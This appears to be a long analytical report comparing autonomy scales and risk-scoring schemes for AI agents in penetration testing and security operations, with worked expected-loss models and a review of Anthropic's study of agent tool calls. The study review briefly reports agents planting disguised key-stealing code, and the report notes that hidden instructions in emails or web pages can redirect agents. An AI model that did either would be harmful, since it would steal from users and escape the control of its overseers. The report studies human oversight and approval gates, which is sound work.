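Whether Level 5 now exists depends on which part of its definition one applies. According to its makers, CAI runs without human intervention, but it does not meet the requirement to handle all tasks in all conditions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that even an improved version succeeded in only 42.9% of trials on practice networks. No human expert could handle everything either. Running without human intervention matters more for risk, because an agent can damage a network without being good at every task.

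Vendors still call products autonomous when people supervise them. *Cobalt launches autonomous pentest for continuous testing* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Autonomous Pentest, a July 2026 service in which human testers review the plans and enforce the limits of every test. Cobalt is open about this, so buyers who read beyond the name should not be misled. XBOW has also become more modest in its claims. After its agent reached first place worldwide, the company wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) that XBOW "augments teams" and isn't there to replace human testers.

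### The six COAST levels

XBOW's expulsion shows how much can depend on a vague phrase such as "automatic scanners". The same problem arises in rules of engagement, the document in which a client and its testers agree what the testers may do. If the rules permit "automated tools", the testers can't tell whether the client has authorised a simple script or an AI agent that writes its own attacks. Securify's *COAST* (Cybersecurity Operations Autonomy Scale for Tooling) provides more precise terms. Its six levels are based on who decides what to do next and what causes a person to become involved.

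At CL0, manual operation, a person starts every action, and the tool performs one predetermined operation each time. For example, a tester hired to examine an insurance company's network might type a command to list the open ports, or channels for incoming connections, on a server. The tester then reads the list and decides what to do next.

At CL1 (automated execution within a fixed scope), the tool repeats one type of operation under rules that a person wrote. It might scan every server on the insurer's network, adding any new ones it discovers within the agreed limits. If it found a login page, it would not start guessing passwords.

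At CL2, automated multi-phase orchestration, the tool runs a chain of different operations and feeds the results of each into the next. It might find servers, scan their ports, identify their software and then try every known attack on that software. A person writes the rule for each transition in advance.

At CL3, the testers give the system a goal and a set of tools, and it works out for itself which tools to use, in what order and with what settings. It can write code to process its findings, but not code that contacts the insurer's computers. It waits for a person's approval before any high-impact action.

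At CL4 the system can also build new tools that act on the targets. For example, if the insurer has an old claims database that none of the supplied tools can read, the system can write a program to probe it. The system still needs approval for high-impact actions.

At CL5, a person sets the goal and scope. The system must stay within that scope but needs no approval for anything it does after that. Securify deliberately left out a further level for a system with no limits.

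Securify sells penetration tests and other security services. Its *Whitepapers* page also promotes continuous testing in place of an annual test. Continuous testing presumably depends on automation, so Securify may gain if clients become more comfortable authorising automated tools. However, the scale itself does little to promote autonomy, since Securify warns that a skilled person with a CL1 tool may find critical flaws that a CL5 system misses. Securify also lets anyone use or adapt the scale for free.

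### Does COAST measure only human involvement?

Securify states that the level measures one thing, "the degree of human involvement in tool operation", and does not directly track operational risk. The definitions only partly support the first claim. A person does less at CL1 than at CL0 because the tool repeats an operation without further commands. Human involvement falls again at CL2, where nobody has to start each new type of operation, and at CL5, where the approval gates disappear.

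The step from CL3 to CL4 is different because a person still approves high-impact actions, but the system can now make new tools that reach the targets. This change is closer to what Feng and colleagues call agency, meaning what an agent's tools enable it to do. Securify could fairly reply that people are less involved at CL4 because they no longer choose all the tools, but that stretches "human involvement" to include supplying tools before the test began.

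Human involvement can even rise between CL2 and CL3. A CL2 tool may attack hundreds of servers without asking, because the definition of CL2 does not require an approval gate, while a CL3 agent has to stop for approval before high-impact actions. A person did write all of the CL2 tool's rules beforehand, as Securify could again point out, but may have done so years ago, without knowing anything about the network on which the tool now runs.

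COAST therefore combines three things: how often a person takes part, whether a person or a machine works out the steps, and whether the machine can extend its own abilities. This combination may be more useful to a client than a measure of human involvement alone. An insurer, for example, has good reason to care whether an agent can write a new, untested attack. But two tools at different levels may receive the same supervision, which matters to anyone using COAST to study how supervision affects accidents.

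The short definitions also leave some agents between levels. The agent that reads log files all night can't change any files. Like a CL3 agent, it uses only the tools it was given, and it has no high-impact action to ask about. But nobody approves anything it does, like a CL5 agent. The two grades would give a client very different impressions of it.

### Audit levels, data levels and permitted ceilings

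One of COAST's two supplementary scales, the audit levels (AL0 to AL3), grades how fully investigators could reconstruct a system's reasoning and actions. It applies only from CL3 upwards, where the system does its own reasoning. Investigators can ask an engineer why she typed a command, but an agent's reasons may be lost unless someone logged them.

The data-handling levels, DH0 to DH2, set limits on where a tool may process sensitive data. They apply to every tool, because a simple CL1 scanner can send the insurer's customer records to an outside service just as a CL5 agent can. An example of a full classification is "COAST 1.0: CL4, AL2, DH1".

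Like Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil, Securify separates a tool's capability level, the most autonomy it can exercise, from its operational level, the autonomy it exercises in a particular job. For example, testers can run a CL5-capable agent at CL4 by turning on approval gates. Vendors state the capability level, clients set the maximum operational level, and testers report the operational level used.

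A software update can change a tool's capability level, although Securify calls that level fixed. The 2023 version of PentestGPT gave a person commands to type, while the January 2026 version could enter them itself. A client who approves a tool by name should therefore specify the version too.

The ceiling can vary between phases of a test. Securify suggests that more autonomy may suit passive information gathering, while strict human control may suit active work on systems, privileged accounts and sensitive data. The insurer might write its rules of engagement as follows:

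| Phase | Permitted ceiling | What the ceiling means |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering public information | CL4, AL2, DH1 | An agent may plan its own work and write new tools, but needs approval for high-impact actions |
| Testing copies of the insurer's systems | CL3, AL2, DH1 | An agent may plan its own work, but may act on targets only with the tools supplied |
| Using administrator accounts on live systems | CL0, DH1 | A tester starts every action |

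Under these rules, the testers could bring a CL5-capable agent but would have to restrict it in every phase, and they could not use it as an agent on the live systems. The last row has no audit level because no machine reasoning would take place there.

The insurer would still have to define "high-impact". If the testers count only deletions, an agent could lock every employee out of their account without approval. The rules also need a list of permitted targets, since a CL0 command aimed at another company's server is still within the ceiling. SANS, a security training organisation, partly addresses this problem with its Security Autonomy Matrix, which sets a separate level for each kind of action.

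Nobody independently checks whether tools or testers stay within their COAST levels. Securify acknowledges this gap and describes the first version of COAST as based on trust.

The 2026 *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has four autonomy levels, from assisted to autonomous. Only 28 of its 173 requirements concern these levels. It puts more weight on other controls, such as staying within scope, limiting how far damage can spread, shutting the platform down and resisting attempts to manipulate the AI. Even at the lowest of three compliance tiers, a platform must keep to its permitted targets and stop immediately on command.

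The first requirement in the OWASP standard is to specify and validate the rules of engagement. Platforms should also not skip autonomy levels under the standard, according to *How to Evaluate Autonomous Penetration Testing Security Vendors in 2026*, a guide from the testing vendor Astra. OWASP lets companies assess themselves and does not certify anyone, so a vendor's claim to meet the standard may be based only on its own assessment.

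### A scale for security operations centres

Defenders have their own autonomy scales. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and an attack can spread before anyone reads the relevant alert, so giving tools too little autonomy is also a risk. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels modelled on SAE's.

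At Level 0, analysts read the logs and block attackers by hand. At Level 1, software ranks the alerts and recommends actions. At Level 2, it prepares a response but waits for approval before critical steps, such as disconnecting an important server. At Level 3, it removes malicious emails and isolates infected computers by itself, and refers unusual cases to an analyst. At Level 4, it handles an attack from detection to recovery, and people audit its decisions afterwards.

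Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy to grant:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk, and T is the analysts' trust in the AI, all between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of complexity and risk. The autonomy level, A, runs from 0 for manual work to 1 for full autonomy. Trust depends on the AI's explainability, past performance and uncertainty.

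Higher risk generally leads to less autonomy, as at ExxonMobil. Mohsin and colleagues would grant autonomy levels of 0.8 to 1.0 for blocking an internet address known to be malicious, but only 0.1 to 0.3 for investigating an attack through a previously unknown flaw.

However, trust can cancel this caution. For a task with the highest possible complexity and risk, each weighted 0.5, the formula reduces to A = T. If trust is 0.5, the task gets Level 2, with human approval. If trust rises to 0.9, the same task gets Level 4, and with complete trust the risk makes no difference. This seems wrong for irreversible actions, because even a very reliable system will occasionally make a mistake.

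Mohsin and colleagues work at two Australian research institutions, Edith Cowan University and CSIRO's Data61, and have a less obvious commercial interest in the levels than the vendors do, although they illustrate the framework with an AI assistant from their own project. The security company SIRP has published a competing scale with six levels. Although SIRP is a vendor, its *SOC Autonomy Framework* attributes confusion in the market to the lack of a "vendor-neutral" framework.

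### Four tools on three scales

Four simple cases show how much the scales differ. Mayoral-Vilches places Nmap at Level 1 and the original PentestGPT at Level 2, and the other grades follow from the published definitions.

| Case | Does a person start or approve actions? | Who works out the steps? | COAST | Mayoral-Vilches | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A port scan typed by hand | Starts each one | A person | CL0 | 1 | 1, at most |
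| A self-spreading worm with fixed logic | Only releases it | A person, in advance | CL2 | No clear level | 5 |
| A model that suggests steps a person executes | Starts each one | The model, with the person's agreement | CL0 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| An agent that asks before high-impact actions | Approves the high-impact ones | The agent | CL3 or CL4 | 3 or 4 | 4 |

The port scan is the easiest to classify. A person decides on it and starts it, so it is at or near the bottom of every scale. Feng and colleagues wrote their levels for AI agents, and a port scanner isn't one, but its user clearly fits their operator role. The level is the same whether the scan covers one computer or every computer in a company.

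The model that suggests steps gets the same COAST level as the port scan, because a person still starts every action. Mayoral-Vilches places it one level higher because the machine does the planning. The difference matters for a tool like the original PentestGPT, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe as a way for people with a limited background to carry out expert work. Such a person may type a dangerous command without understanding it. COAST would still classify this as full human control, even though the person might contribute little beyond typing.

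The agent that asks before high-impact actions is at CL3 if it uses only the tools supplied and at CL4 if it can build new ones that act on targets. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it is at Level 4 in both cases because the user is an approver. Mayoral-Vilches's criteria conflict, since an agent that performs all the stages should be at Level 4, but a system that requires human clicks can be no higher than Level 3.

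Worms are the hardest programs to place on these scales. A worm copies itself from one computer to another, as NotPetya did in 2017. Once released, it scans for vulnerable machines, breaks into them and repeats the process from each one without anyone's approval. Yet it does no reasoning, because its author wrote every step in advance.

On COAST, the worm is closest to CL2, a chain of different operations under fixed rules, although it has no agreed scope to stay within. It is hard to place on Mayoral-Vilches's scale because it scans and exploits without a person, which suggests Level 3, but it can't plan, and he puts scripted attacks in the lower levels. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it would be at Level 5 if it counted as an agent, since its user can only watch. However, their Level 5 user has an emergency switch, which a worm's author may not have.

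COAST therefore ranks the worm below the agent that asks permission, while Feng and colleagues' levels rank it above. The worm is low on COAST because it does no reasoning, and high on the other scale because no person is involved. A low COAST level can mean that a person is in control or only that the software is simple. If the insurer set a ceiling of CL2 to keep out unpredictable AI, it would exclude the agent that asks before breaking into a server but permit a script that breaks into every server within scope without asking. The insurer could avoid this by requiring approval for high-impact actions at every level.

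## How human involvement affects the size of a loss

An insurer that caps the autonomy of its testers' tools presumably expects smaller losses. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) support that expectation in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arguing that risks to people increase with a system's autonomy: "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise". Securify, which wrote the scale used in the insurer's rules, warns against treating its higher levels as riskier. Neither bases its view on records of losses, so their disagreement has to be judged on their reasoning.

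### The argument that risk rises with autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, grade agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest of their five levels, the program prints what the model writes. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it picks which function to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. They call only this level fully autonomous, and they oppose building systems that can write and run new code beyond predefined constraints.

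They collected statements about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies, news reports and research. They sorted the claimed benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how each would change as autonomy rises. They concluded that risk rises for nine of the values. They expect more autonomy to bring both benefits and risks for the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability). Many of the risks exist at every level of autonomy, because the underlying language model can be wrong no matter who supervises it.

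"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" gives several reasons that concern missing supervision. A model that misreads a request may pick the wrong tool, but an agent working through many steps will build on the mistake. Steps that look safe individually can also combine to cause harm, and by design nobody checks each one. The paper's closing example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

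Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, and that an agent able to write its own code could open a security breach its developers never foresaw. These serious risks come from access to the account and the freedom to run code, which Feng and colleagues would call agency rather than autonomy. GPT-Academic, for example, can run arbitrary code but always consults its user, so it might rank at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale but near the bottom of Feng and colleagues'. Risk rises with autonomy on Mitchell and colleagues' scale partly because wider powers count as more autonomy.

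Mitchell and colleagues also respond to supporters of full autonomy. Some supporters argue that strong AI could compensate for human error and irrationality. Others point out that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous and might help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system, but they do not answer the argument about human error, which matters most for an engineer typing commands by hand.

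Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) later also argued against full autonomy in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, giving 12 arguments and 15 reported examples of AI misbehaviour and other risks. However, they define full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs to reach a goal its user chose could be fully autonomous under Mitchell and colleagues' definition but not under this one, so the two papers would rule out different systems.

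Adewumi and colleagues also think an autonomous weapon without responsible oversight could threaten humanity at the middle of their three levels, where it adapts to its surroundings but doesn't set its own goals. The danger then comes at least as much from its being a weapon as from its level of autonomy. They also discuss authors who favour full autonomy, including Riesen, who makes a moral case for weapons that reliably follow the laws of war. They object that Riesen doesn't explain how anyone would confirm that a weapon follows them.

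*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that greater autonomy can leave fewer chances for human review, but argues that the effect depends on access restrictions, the boundaries of the task and ways to interrupt the system.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the stronger claim that autonomy "multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction". This is plausible at the top of the paper's scale, where a system can extend its own reach by acquiring resources, creating further agents or changing its own deployment. It is less plausible at lower levels, because a deletion destroys the same data whether or not somebody confirmed it.

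*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that help run computer networks, proposes as a design rule that greater autonomy makes failures more severe. An agent has read-only access at the bottom of the paper's autonomy scale and gains permission to change the network at higher levels, so the rule would hold even if supervision made no difference to severity. The paper describes the rule as qualitative, not as a measurement.

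### Securify's objection

Securify states that a COAST level "does not correlate directly with operational risk", because a destructive action that a person carries out by hand (CL0, the lowest level) can still be catastrophic. It treats a job's risk profile, techniques and objective as context outside the scale.

This example shows that a low autonomy level doesn't guarantee low risk, but showing that levels and losses are uncorrelated would take data on many tools and what went wrong with them. Securify also assumes that autonomy can add risk, since it suggests strict human control for work with privileged accounts and sensitive data.

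Zheng and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumption about the lowest level, A1, where an agent carries out single tasks on command. They expect any error to stay within that task and the person who gave the command to correct it, so they think the risk is acceptable for most applications. These expectations are reasonable for a model that recognises patterns in data and returns an answer. But the engineer who deleted the production database also gave a single command, and she could not undo the deletion because she had no backup.

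Mitchell and colleagues' claim is most convincing when it compares the same system under more and less human control. Securify compares different actions, so both can be right. A company that stops reviewing an agent's deletions will probably lose more data, but the agent may still be less dangerous than an engineer with an administrator's password.

### A simple model of expected loss

A short formula separates the two comparisons:

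Expected loss = n × p × (1 − d) × s

Here n is the number of actions and p is the chance that a given action is wrong. The interception rate, d, is the share of wrong actions that someone or something stops before they take effect. The average loss when a wrong action takes effect is s. The result is an average over many repetitions of the same job.

Autonomy mainly changes n and d. An unsupervised agent can take far more actions than a person could type or approve, and nobody is there to stop the wrong ones. Autonomy may also raise or lower p. Mitchell and colleagues note that hunger, mood and lack of sleep make people inconsistent but don't affect agents, and that language models can still respond differently to similar situations.

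The size of a loss, s, depends mainly on permissions and reversibility. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents handle risk, breaks the size of a harm into several factors, including how harmful the direct result is, how many people or systems it affects, how much else depends on the affected component, and whether anyone can undo it. The direct harm of leaked passwords is the same whether they go to one person or a thousand, but the scale differs. An administrator may be able to restore a deleted file but not reverse what happened while it was missing.

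The following numbers are invented. They compare an engineer who deletes databases by hand with an agent that reads log files all night.

| Case | n | p | d | s | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual deletions | 10 | 0.002 | 0 | $5,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Unsupervised log reading | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0 | $0.50 | $5,000 |

The agent acts 100,000 times as often as the engineer and is five times as likely to be wrong each time, yet its expected loss is one-twentieth of hers. The 50 cents might be the cost of the time someone wastes on a misread log entry. If misread entries instead cost $50 on average, because some of them hid a real attack, the agent's expected loss would be $500,000, which is more than the engineer's. The example shows that more autonomy can go with a smaller loss, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

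The interception rate also applies to people's actions. If a colleague checked each manual deletion and caught 95% of the wrong ones, the engineer's expected loss would fall to $5,000, the same as the agent's. The deletions would still be at CL0 because a person would start each one, so the COAST level wouldn't reflect the lower loss.

Comparing different jobs in this way shows little about the effect of supervision, which can only be measured if the job stays the same. Suppose an agent has to make 1,000 deletions, each with a 0.001 chance of being wrong, and a wrong deletion costs $50,000. These numbers are invented too, but the two non-zero interception rates below, 13.6% and 89%, come from experiments on human approval.

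| Interception rate | Wrong deletions expected to take effect | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $50,000 |
| 0.136 | 0.864 | $43,200 |
| 0.89 | 0.11 | $5,500 |

For the same task, removing a good approver makes the expected loss about nine times as large, as Mitchell and colleagues would predict. Removing a poor approver adds only $6,800, or about 16%. The autonomy level would be the same with either approver, because it depends on whether somebody must approve the deletions, not on how many mistakes that person catches.

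Removing approval may also increase n. If the agent could then make 10,000 deletions in the same time, its expected loss would rise to $500,000, but it would also do ten times the work, so the loss per deletion would still be $50. A company comparing a fast agent with a slow one should therefore look at the loss per task as well as the total, because a higher total may only reflect more work.

### Recovering from a mistake

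Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, have published a more detailed relative of this formula. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the calculation that banks use for bad loans, which multiplies the chance of default, the share of the money lost and the amount at stake. For an agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius. Severity depends partly on recoverability:

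Severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

Recoverability, ψ, is the chance that someone detects the harm in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. Unlike the interception rate, it applies after the action has taken effect.

In the fixed deletion task, suppose someone notices 80% of wrong deletions in time and can restore the data in 90% of those cases. Then ψ is 0.72, and the average cost of a wrong deletion falls from $50,000 to $14,000. The expected loss for the whole task, without any approval, is also $14,000. On these invented numbers, working backups would save much more than the poor approver but less than the good one, and adding them wouldn't change the agent's autonomy.

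Recovery can't undo irreversible harm, as when a stolen dataset has already left the company. Requiring approval for a transfer can help prevent such harm, but only as far as the approver catches mistakes. An agent without permission to make the transfer can't make it at all. Nagaraj and Lee argue that irreversible harm can be prevented only by making the dangerous action impossible, but their proof assumes that review cannot intercept that action. Approval gates are meant to intercept it, and in one of Nagaraj and Lee's own simulations, review reduces the chance of an irreversible transfer.

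### Repeated errors, speed and delay

An average doesn't show how the losses are distributed. In the first invented example, the engineer has about a 98% chance of making all ten deletions correctly and losing nothing, and a 2% chance of losing at least $5 million. The log-reading agent will cost close to $5,000 almost every time, if its errors are independent. A company could budget for a $5,000 loss but might not survive a $5 million one.

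Errors are often not independent. In the task with 1,000 deletions, the agent might misunderstand its instructions and apply that misunderstanding to every deletion. If the chance of that is 0.001, the expected loss is still $50,000, but it now comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 million. An approver could recognise the first wrong deletion and stop the rest, unless they shared the agent's misunderstanding and approved them all.

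Separate agents can also repeat an error if they run on the same AI model. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 256 agents and calculated how large a financial buffer each would need to cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. The buffer was $153 per agent when the agents failed independently and $782 when they shared a model. The parameters are illustrative, so the gap matters more than the amounts. An autonomy level describes one system, so it would be the same in both cases.

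The simple formula also treats its terms as independent, so it underestimates the expected loss when an attack worsens several at once. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, an attacker interferes with 3% of an agent's sessions. The attack raises the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.004 to 0.18, lowers recoverability from 0.85 to 0.25, and makes the blast radius two and a half times as large. Multiplying the average values of these factors gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the average in the simulation is $1,775. The attacked sessions account for 98% of the worst 1% of outcomes.

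The same model offers a way to judge how much a longer unsupervised run adds. If h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is:

1 − (1 − h)^T

With h at 0.004, the chance is about 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. Doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the chance under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, although they describe the growth as faster than proportional. During an attack, with h at 0.18, the chance over 12 steps is about 91%. In this simulation, an attacker's influence raises the chance much more than doubling the number of steps does.

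Speed matters most when an error repeats, because the damage then grows until someone notices. Suppose a faulty agent deletes one customer record a second and a confused employee deletes one a minute. If a colleague notices each problem after ten minutes, the agent has deleted 600 records and the employee ten. Requiring a person to approve each deletion would slow the agent to that person's pace, which would limit the damage even if the approver had poor judgement.

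An engineer can delete a million records with a single typed command before anyone notices. An analyst could count this as one action that causes an enormous loss or as a million deletions that each cause a small one. The total is the same, but the analyst would attribute it to the engineer's permissions in the first case and to the number of actions in the second. Anyone comparing agents with people has to count their actions in the same way.

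Human attention is also limited. Nagaraj and Lee assume that reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they look at, but can't look at everything when many actions need attention at once. In the deletion task, suppose the good approver has time to check only 100 of the 1,000 deletions, chosen at random. The overall interception rate drops from 0.89 to 0.089, and the expected loss rises from $5,500 to $45,550. The approver is as careful as before but now prevents less loss than the poor approver who checks every deletion.

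Waiting for approval can also cause a loss, but the formula leaves this out because it counts only wrong actions. If a security team takes an hour to approve disconnecting an infected computer, the infection may spread to the rest of the network in that time, even if the team makes no wrong decision.

### Separate permissions for separate actions

Several published schemes include other factors alongside the autonomy level. The Security Autonomy Matrix from SANS does this in a table, without calculating a score. The table has a row for each security task in which an agent's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. In each row, the security leader sets separate autonomy levels for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting.

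The matrix has five levels. At the Manual level, a person does all the work. At Advisory, the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out. At Supervised, the AI acts after a person approves. At Conditional, it acts alone within set limits and passes exceptions to a person. At Independent, it acts alone and a person audits its actions afterwards.

The leader decides where to require approval by weighing how far the damage from a mistake could spread against how fast someone could reverse it. The agent may act alone only if people can undo the action before the damage spreads. Unlike the simple formula, this rule accounts for the time needed to notice and repair a mistake.

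For example, an agent that removes fraudulent emails might search every mailbox by itself but need approval for each deletion, because a mistake could permanently destroy a legitimate message. If the company sends removed messages to a quarantine folder instead, an administrator can restore any that the agent got wrong, so the agent can handle routine removals alone. In the formula, the company has reduced s and can accept a lower d.

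A change counts as a write if the agent can undo it by itself, in the same system and without a saved copy, and as a delete if it can't. Disconnecting a computer from the network is a write because the agent can reconnect it, while stopping a running program is a delete because the contents of its memory are lost. A delete is still a delete when there is a backup, because the backup might fail when someone needs it.

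An agent's read access needs limits too. Reading changes nothing, but it can expose confidential data, and an email or web page may contain hidden instructions that redirect the agent. The log-reading agent is much riskier if it can also send messages. If the company grants read and send permissions separately, it could let the agent read without approval and require approval for anything it sends.

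Each row also lists the person accountable for the agent's actions, the harm that could still happen, and the date the permissions expire. After that date, any grant above Supervised drops to Supervised until that person renews it. A level is therefore meant to be revised based on the agent's record. However, SANS does not specify how large a blast radius is too large, so two leaders could reasonably set different gates for the same work.

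### Scores and tiers

Liu and colleagues use stricter rules in the TrustX framework. An agent is high risk if it has the top autonomy level or gets the worst score, 3, on any of the twelve dimensions. Otherwise, it is low risk if it scores 1 on every dimension and medium risk if its highest score is 2. An average score of at least 1.5 also counts towards medium risk, and autonomy levels 3 and 4 can move a borderline case from low to medium. Low scores can't offset a 3 or the top autonomy level, so the rules can't reflect how one small term in the loss formula shrinks the whole product.

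Liu and colleagues' illustrative scores oddly rank a decision-support system, which only advises people, as riskier than a transaction agent, which can execute purchases and payments. The decision-support system averages 1.42 but is high risk because it may handle regulated data. The transaction agent averages 1.25 and is medium risk. It scores 1 for authority to act, which they define as the score for systems that only read or advise. Changing that one score to 3, for full authority to execute transactions, would make the agent high risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

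Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) offer a formula in *Recursive Governance*, which is about AI agents at financial institutions. Nagaraj is also an author of the Federal Reserve paper. An agent's risk score, R, is:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the greatest harm a wrong output could cause, scored from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, scored from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. T is a score for the agent's tools. Each tool adds 0.5 if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones, up to a total of 20. Agents scoring at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, the highest-risk tier. Scores from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and lower scores are in Tier 3. TrustX numbers its tiers in the opposite order.

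Multiplying I by A is sensible because removing supervision then raises the score more where the possible harm is greater. One extra level of autonomy adds 6 points for an agent with the maximum impact but only 0.6 for one with the minimum. The limit on T prevents a long list of harmless tools from inflating the score. An agent with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2, while adding everything up would give it 32.

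But the formula relies heavily on human approval. If a person approves every action, A is 1 and the highest possible score is 14.0, so the agent is always in the lowest-risk tier, even if it can make irreversible transfers of any size. Moving from no review to full approval cuts the product of I and A by 80%. If the score were proportional to expected loss, this would assume an interception rate of 0.8, far higher than that of the poor approver in the deletion example.

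The formula may also count human approval twice. The benchmark for an impact of 10 is direct access to a trading or credit system without human confirmation, so a grader could lower both I and A for the same approval step.

Reviewers applying Zheng and colleagues' framework for separating capability from permission use ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaire, rather than a formula, to judge whether the risk at each operational level is acceptable. At A3, where the agent needs a safeguard such as approval or a way to undo its actions, they also have to decide which actions count as reversible. Changes that a coding agent saves to a shared code store count as reversible because people can return to an earlier version, but commands that an agent sends to an industrial chemical process do not.

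The table shows that the four schemes give different results for the two simple cases, an assistant that irreversibly deletes production databases when an engineer tells it to and the agent that reads logs all night. The results for Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula assume the maximum impact and one irreversible tool for the assistant, and the minimum impact and one internal read-only tool for the agent.

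| Scheme | Deletions on an engineer's order | Unsupervised log reading |
|---|---|---|
| Security Autonomy Matrix | Delete, at Supervised | Read, at Independent |
| Liu and colleagues | High risk, because nobody can reverse the deletions | High risk, because of the top autonomy level |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Lowest-risk tier, with a score of 8.0 | Lowest-risk tier, with a score of 3.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A1, if reviewers accept the risk | A4, if reviewers accept the risk |

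TrustX puts both systems in its highest-risk tier and *Recursive Governance* puts both in its lowest, even though the expected losses from their jobs could easily differ by a factor of 20. The matrix separates the two jobs because it records what the agent does as well as who approves its actions. Zheng and colleagues' levels also separate them, but the riskier job has the lower level.

None of these schemes has a published test against real losses. SANS illustrates its matrix with invented rows, Liu and colleagues describe their scores as illustrative, and Zheng and colleagues report two deployments without any loss figures. Narayanan and Nagaraj ran their framework on a simulated inventory of 17 agents. When they made a trade-execution agent fail, the software blocked the six agents that depended on its output and let the other ten continue. This confirms that the blocking rule works as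 designed, but the simulation included no losses, so it couldn't test whether the risk scores predict them. A proper test would score a large group of agents in advance, record the losses from each one's mistakes, and check whether the combined score predicted those losses better than the autonomy level alone.

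## What records of deployed systems show

Such a test would require data on how autonomously each system works and the losses its mistakes cause. Published records of AI agents contain a good deal about autonomy and possible harm but very little about actual losses. Driving records cover both autonomy and actual losses, at least for some levels.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use agents that run on the company's Claude models. Its broadest sample is 998,481 tool calls picked at random from thousands of customers' traffic. The researchers had Claude rate each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means the action would do no harm if it went wrong, and 10 means it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one means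 it seemed to be working independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores.

| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting code that steals access keys, disguised as a normal feature | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for a user | 4.4 | 3.2 |
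| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that computer systems are working properly | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The system checks, a real counterpart to the agent that reads log files all night, got one of the highest autonomy scores and almost the lowest possible risk score. The agents moving chemicals mostly followed instructions, but a mistake could injure someone. These clusters fit well with Securify's view that a low autonomy level can go with high risk. The first row fits the opposite view because it scores high on both autonomy and risk.

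Anthropic published the clusters in the table as examples of the extremes, so they can't show whether risk and autonomy generally rise together. Selecting clusters that are high in risk or high in autonomy leaves out those that are low in both, which makes the two scores look more opposed than they are. In a chart of all the clusters, which gives a fairer picture, autonomy varied widely, the great majority of actions were low-risk, and the corner for high risk and high autonomy was "sparsely populated but not empty". The sample has too few risky actions for the chart to show much about the effect of autonomy in dangerous work.

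The risk score measures only how bad a mistake could be, which is close to *s* in the simple loss formula. It doesn't count mistakes, and the study has no record of the losses they caused. The ratings are also rough. Claude rated cryptocurrency trading as less risky than fixing a website, even though a programmer can usually undo a bad fix and a bad trade can lose money permanently. Anthropic advises readers to use the scores to compare actions and not to rely much on any single score.

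About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. The 73% is an upper bound because, when the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported none. At least a quarter of the calls therefore probably had no visible supervision.

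Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible. If these were spread evenly, an agent making 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call. But they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, and many do little harm, such as Anthropic's example of an email to a customer.

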